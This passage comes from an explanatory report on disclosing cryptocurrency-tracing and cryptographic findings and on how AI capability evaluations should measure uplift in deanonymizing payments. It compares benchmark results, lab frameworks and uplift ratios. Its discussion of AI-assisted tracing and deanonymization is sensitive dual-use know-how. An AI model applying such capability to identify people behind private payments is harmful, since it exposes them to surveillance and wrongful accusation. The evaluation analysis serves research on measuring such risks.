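- Justice means sharing burdens and benefits fairly, but past payers bear most of the risk of publication while future payers get the repair.
- Respect for law and public interest includes openness about methods, but users live under many governments, and one may treat as a crime what another protects.

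The principles still help researchers design experiments. Whatever one thinks of Monero, they favor testing on one's own nodes and not identifying strangers.

### Restricting cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described a similar dilemma in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing the methods or exact discovery dates. They plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027 and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

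Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and the company evidently publishes more freely in such cases.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing research a day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing flaws in systems people use, but argues that slower research would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. Goldwasser adds that cryptography earns trust through open study and repeated attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

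The companies cite her article with approval, and the two positions are compatible as long as the restrictions are temporary. But outside cryptographers can't examine a method they haven't seen, and the statement gives no date for releasing it. Partial disclosure also has a drawback. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

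Goldwasser's argument about adversaries also applies to tracing, and is probably stronger there. Anyone can download Monero's ledger and study it with ordinary statistics, whereas the cryptographic findings came from models that the public can't use. Her argument about trust applies too, since people don't have much reason to trust a privacy system that nobody has tried to trace.

The companies' choice of whom to tell first is a poor model for Monero research. A government has good reason to want internet encryption repaired, because its own systems depend on it, but the US government pays for Monero tracing. A researcher who reported a Monero weakness only to the authorities would be telling those likely to exploit it, and the developers might never hear of it.

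A cryptographic break is also easier to verify than a tracing guess. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check a full attack on a signature scheme by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. Nothing on Monero's ledger can confirm a guess based on OSPEAD in the same way. Withholding details therefore hinders outsiders from judging a tracing method more than it hinders them from judging a cryptographic break.

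The permanence of blockchain records sets them apart from encrypted messages less than it seems, because someone who has stored encrypted messages can also read them later if the cryptography fails. But that person had to intercept the messages first, while anyone can get a copy of a blockchain.

### What to publish, and when

None of these cases was a simple choice between publishing and staying silent:

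| Case | Made public | Held back | Repair at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSPEAD, 2025 | Warning, method, code and estimate | The attack, for more than three years | Designed but not in use |
| Ten-block bug, 2023 | The flaw and its cause | Full explanation, for about two months | Released |
| Tor study, 2026 | Method, test results and proposed repairs | Not stated | Proposed |
| Account study, 2026 | Method in outline and success rates | Code, prompts, data and names | None that is reliable |
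| US tax agency contracts, 2020 | Contractors and maximum price | Methods and results | Not applicable |
| Joint statement, 2026 | Existence of the weaknesses | Methods and discovery dates | Replacement under way |

The best argument for publication is that it has improved Monero. Möser and colleagues' draft helped bring about better decoys in 2017, which protected far more payments than the study had exposed. Publication also helps people who are wrongly accused because of a tracing method, since they can't contest its error rate if nobody has measured it. Both arguments apply even if the police already have the method, and the second should appeal to people who want more tracing as well as to those who want less.

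The case against publication is strongest when no fix is coming and users can't act on the warning. Publishing then mainly helps observers who could not have developed the method themselves. This concern grows as AI agents get better at turning a written method into working software, because withholding the code may soon do little to protect people.

Publishing a list of traced payments is harder to justify than publishing a method. Readers can learn how well the method works from totals and error rates, and adding the list would mostly harm the people on it. Researchers can often avoid creating such a list, as Smirnov and colleagues did by simulating a leak.

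If developers can repair a flaw within weeks, it is reasonable to report it privately with a short deadline, even though the delay protects past payers less than it would elsewhere. OSPEAD shows the danger of waiting for a repair without a deadline. Monero users made payments for more than three years with decoys that the researcher knew to be poor, and the improved decoys were still not in use when the wait ended.

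## How should capability evaluations rate uplift in tracing?

A rating of uplift should compare what a particular user can trace with an AI model and what the same user can trace with the best tools that don't need it. It should also measure wrong links and cost, because a model can make tracing much cheaper without making it more accurate. No laboratory appears to publish such a rating. The closest test published by a laboratory is of linking social media accounts, not payments.

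In this section, deanonymization means linking a payment to its source, its destination or a real person, except in that laboratory test, where it means finding accounts that belong to the same person.

### Measuring what a model adds

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing three arrangements on the same tasks: people using ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people using the model. Their main measure is the ratio

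U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

Suppose people alone solve 20% of cases, the model alone solves 50%, and people with the model solve 60%. U is then 3, and most of the gain comes from the model. If people with the model solved only 45%, U would still be 2.25, even though they would solve more cases by leaving the whole task to the model.

The US standards agency NIST takes a similar approach, known as marginal risk, in its draft guidelines *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, the question is how much risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools an actor already has.

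Measured uplift for Monero depends heavily on the baseline. An agent that picked the real coin in 24% of rings would do almost four times better than a blind guess among 16 coins, but its uplift over the best existing tool, a statistical method based on coin ages, would be zero.

Ratios can mislead even when the comparison is right. Raising precision from 90% to 99% gives a U of only 1.1, but it cuts the share of wrong links from 10% to 1%. If people can't do a task at all without the model, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people a new capability.

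### Trials, benchmarks and expert ratings

Only a trial with human participants measures uplift directly. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Eight were about chemical, biological or similar weapons, one was about cyberattacks, and none were about tracing. Four did not give a sample size, and one had only eight people in each group.

Small trials can miss a real effect. Suppose three of ten people succeed without a model and six of ten succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time, so the researchers would report no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also say that researchers who claim a model is safe should show that any effect is too small to matter,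 rather than just report that they didn't find one.

Trials of dangerous skills usually rely on safer substitute tasks, and the results may not carry over to the real tasks. CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model rather than the internet alone. If their chance had been 50% without the model, it would have been 82% with it. But in a laboratory trial with 153 people, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the several stages of the work.

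Following stolen money across Ethereum is a substitute task for tracing a hidden payment, but nobody has shown that success at the first predicts success at the second. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether a substitute predicts results on similar tasks, but they are inconsistent about how well it should do so. Their main text suggests it should explain more than 25% of the variation in results, but an appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

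An automated benchmark tests the model without human participants. Researchers can easily repeat it for each new model and compare the scores with those of ordinary programs, but it doesn't show what a person would achieve with the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula fitted to earlier trials. That would not yet work for tracing because there have been no such trials.

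Experts can also rate a model's usefulness on a scale, say from 1 to 10. This is quick, and it can cover tasks that would be unethical to test. However, two experts might both give a model a 7 for tracing while one imagines a detective with commercial software and the other imagines a stalker with a web browser. Their ratings are also only opinions about uplift until somebody compares them with measured results.

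### What laboratories test now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second list, for further research, covers long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Neither list includes tracing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the same three categories. The lists may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version of the framework in August.

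Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't list tracing either. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models.

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions a "tracking and surveillance suite" but places it under safeguards and harmlessness. These tests examine how a model responds to requests that may break the company's rules. They don't measure uplift, because a model that refuses every request to find someone may still be very good at finding people.

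Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) contains the closest thing to a tracing test. The company generated artificial social media posts for two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and built 200 tasks from them. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and who might be of interest to an intelligence agency. Claude Mythos Preview was the best at linking accounts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones.

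A typical task contained 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take an analyst 2.5 hours to read. Mythos Preview completed its assessment in about 11 minutes, roughly one-fourteenth of that time. But Anthropic didn't test how accurate an analyst would have been, and it acknowledges that its evaluations "do not measure uplift directly".

In another test, at least one of six models located 135 of 1,697 Twitter users to within a kilometer of their presumed home. Anthropic judged 23 of these results to be mostly lucky guesses. Neither test involved payments, but both skills could help someone identify the person behind a payment.

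A laboratory may have tested financial tracing privately or reported a result elsewhere, such as in the body of a system card. CSIS describes government tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. For now, the published measurements of tracing agents come mainly from academic benchmarks.

### One agent, several ratings

ABF-Bench tested agents and simple programs on following stolen coins across Ethereum and Bitcoin, and its figures are enough to work out a rating. It had no human participants, so the ratios below compare the purpose-built agent with other methods.

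| Compared with | Measure | Agent | Other method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first program | Movements recovered | 75% | 88% | 0.85 |
| Largest-payment-first program | Movements recovered | 75% | 54% | 1.4 |
| Codex, with the same model | Movements recovered | 75% | 47% | 1.6 |
| Best of three programs, picked with hindsight | Evidence found after a quarter of the query budget | 39% | 35% | 1.1 |
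| Breadth-first program | Payments into unnamed custodial services reached | 63% | 87% | 0.72 |
| Any of the three programs | Stops at unnamed custodial services it had reached | 89% | 0% | Infinite |
| Novice with ordinary tools | Any | | Not measured | Unknown |

For an agency that can run the breadth-first program, the agent does not increase the final share of movements recovered. It is slightly ahead of the program in finding evidence early in the search, but not later.

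The ratio is infinite because the programs have no rule for unnamed services, though it looks like the new capability that Vaccaro and colleagues would flag. It is unknown how much the agent would add for an analyst who can look up exchanges in a commercial database.

The breadth-first program is the fairer baseline for the agent because it was the best existing tool in the test. Someone who wanted to promote the agent could instead compare it with the largest-payment-first program and report an improvement of about 40%. The comparison with Codex measures the software around the model, not the model itself.

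The rating also depends on the size of the case. Yu and colleagues found that the agent recovered 82% of movements in the smallest third of tasks but 69% in the largest third.

A novice's uplift could be large or small, depending on the agent and on how much the novice could recover without one. Suppose a novice could recover 10% of the movements using free websites and, if given an agent, would submit its report unchanged. U would be 7.5 with the purpose-built agent and 4.7 with Codex. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, so the choice of agent would decide whether the result counted as a concern. If the novice could recover 40% without an agent, U would be below 2 with either one.

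The novice might also ask a language model to write the breadth-first program. If that program reached 88%, as the one in ABF-Bench did, the result would count as uplift from AI for the novice, although 88% is the baseline without AI for an agency with its own programmers.

### Which existing tools count?

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators consider whether people could already have caused a harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools, with 2021 as an example of a cutoff. For tracing, using this cutoff could lead them to credit AI with progress it didn't make. OSPEAD's estimate of how long Monero users hold their coins was published in 2025 and used conventional statistics. An agent that only applied this estimate would look much better than the tools of 2021.

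Google DeepMind considers other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, another release probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision, but it can hide gradual change. If ten releases in a row each improve tracing by 10%, each step looks small, but together they improve it by a factor of 2.6.

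An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting two comparisons, one with the best current tools that don't use a language model and one with the best model already available. The first shows what language models have added overall, and the second shows what the new release adds.

### Why tracing is hard to rate

Evaluators can check whether a trace is correct on transparent ledgers and in simulations, but rarely for ordinary Monero payments, so their ratings will be most reliable for payments that were never well hidden.

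Wrong answers about hidden payments can also look convincing. Suppose novices investigate 100 such payments. On their own, they name the right person twice and give up on the rest. With a model's help, they name 20 people correctly and 30 wrongly. Their recall has risen tenfold, so U is 10, but their precision has fallen from 100% to 40%. An expert who grades reports by how persuasive they are could miss this loss of precision.

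A fraud victim's investigator and a robber looking for a rich target can use the same skill, so a high U doesn't show whether a model does more good than harm. This weakens Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation to accept false alarms rather than overlook a model that enables a catastrophe. That makes sense for biological weapons, but in tracing, a false alarm could lead a company to block a tool that helps victims recover their money, so the harms from the two kinds of error are closer in size.

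Finally, a measure of accuracy leaves out cost. Anthropic argues that what protects people from intelligence targeting is often "not secrecy so much as cost". Suppose an investigator names someone in every case, at $2,000 per case, and is right 60% of the time. With a model, the cost falls to $50 and the success rate to 50%. Measured by accuracy, U is 0.83, which suggests that the model is a hindrance. Measured by correct names per dollar, it is

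(0.50 ÷ 50) ÷ (0.60 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 33.

Without the model, the investigator could handle 50 cases with $100,000, naming 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly. With the model, the investigator could handle 2,000 cases for the same money, naming 1,000 people correctly and 1,000 wrongly. A rating should include both the 33-fold rise in people correctly identified and the 50-fold rise in people wrongly accused.

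### What a sound rating would report

CSIS lists six things that any evaluation of a dangerous capability should cover: the harmful outcome, the actor and their existing resources, the obstacle that the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise, the obstacles that remain, and any benefit to defenders. A tracing evaluation should also specify which link it tests, how often the answers are wrong, and how the evaluators know. The table applies these requirements to ABF-Bench:

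| What to report | What ABF-Bench provides |
|---|---|
| Link tested | Movements of stolen coins between addresses, up to the point where they mix with other money |
| User | None, since the agents worked alone |
| Best existing tool | A breadth-first program, but no analyst with commercial software |
| Successes and errors | 75% of movements recovered, against the program's 88%; 92% of reported movements in the answer key, against 78% |
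| How answers were checked | A program compared each claim with ledger records |
| Cost | $9.40 per task for the model, with no figure for human labor |
| Uncertainty | 31 tasks from one theft, with large differences between runs of the same task |
| Prior knowledge | The theft happened before the models' release, so they may have memorized parts of it |
| Remaining obstacles | Mixers and exchanges, where the trail usually ends |
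| Benefit to defenders | Possibly earlier leads, but no measurement of money recovered |

These entries support an uplift rating only for organizations that follow visible payments and already have a good search program, not for novices or for hidden payments.

A single overall score would hide this. If an evaluator gave the agent 6 out of 10 for "tracing", readers might assume the agent could follow Monero payments, which the benchmark never tested.

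### Should laboratories track it as a risk?

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Tracing arguably meets the last condition, because nobody can make an observer forget a link. The harm could also count as new, since OpenAI considers cost and scale as well as what is technically possible.

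Severity is the main obstacle. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If being traced cost each victim $10,000 on average, $200 billion in damage would require 20 million victims. A government that used tracing to hunt down a movement's donors might gravely injure thousands of people, but it would also need police, prisons and usually an exchange's customer records, so an evaluator would have to estimate how much the model had contributed.

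Supporters of tracking can reply that a threshold designed for catastrophes misses harms that are serious for each victim and spread over many people. A trial run now would also show how well people trace payments with today's tools and models, which researchers can't fully reconstruct later. And if downloadable models stay close behind the best ones, as Kimi K3 did on Anthropic's easier tasks, a company's own safeguards will protect people only briefly.

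Opponents of tracking this capability can point out that no published trial has measured any uplift in tracing hidden payments. Tracking it could also lead to restrictions. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model that reaches the "High" level for biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Similar restrictions on tracing would hinder victims and small investigators, while large agencies could still use specialist software and criminals could use downloadable models.

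Laboratories could also measure tracing without making releases depend on the result, much as Anthropic has published tests of account linking. Another possibility is the lower tier that Google DeepMind added to its framework in April 2026 for risks that are significant but fall short of its critical thresholds. The company may extend that tier to new subjects.

Current evidence best supports regular, published testing without automatic restrictions. The case for restrictions would be much stronger if a trial found that people with few resources could use a model to identify who sent private payments, cheaply and with few mistakes.
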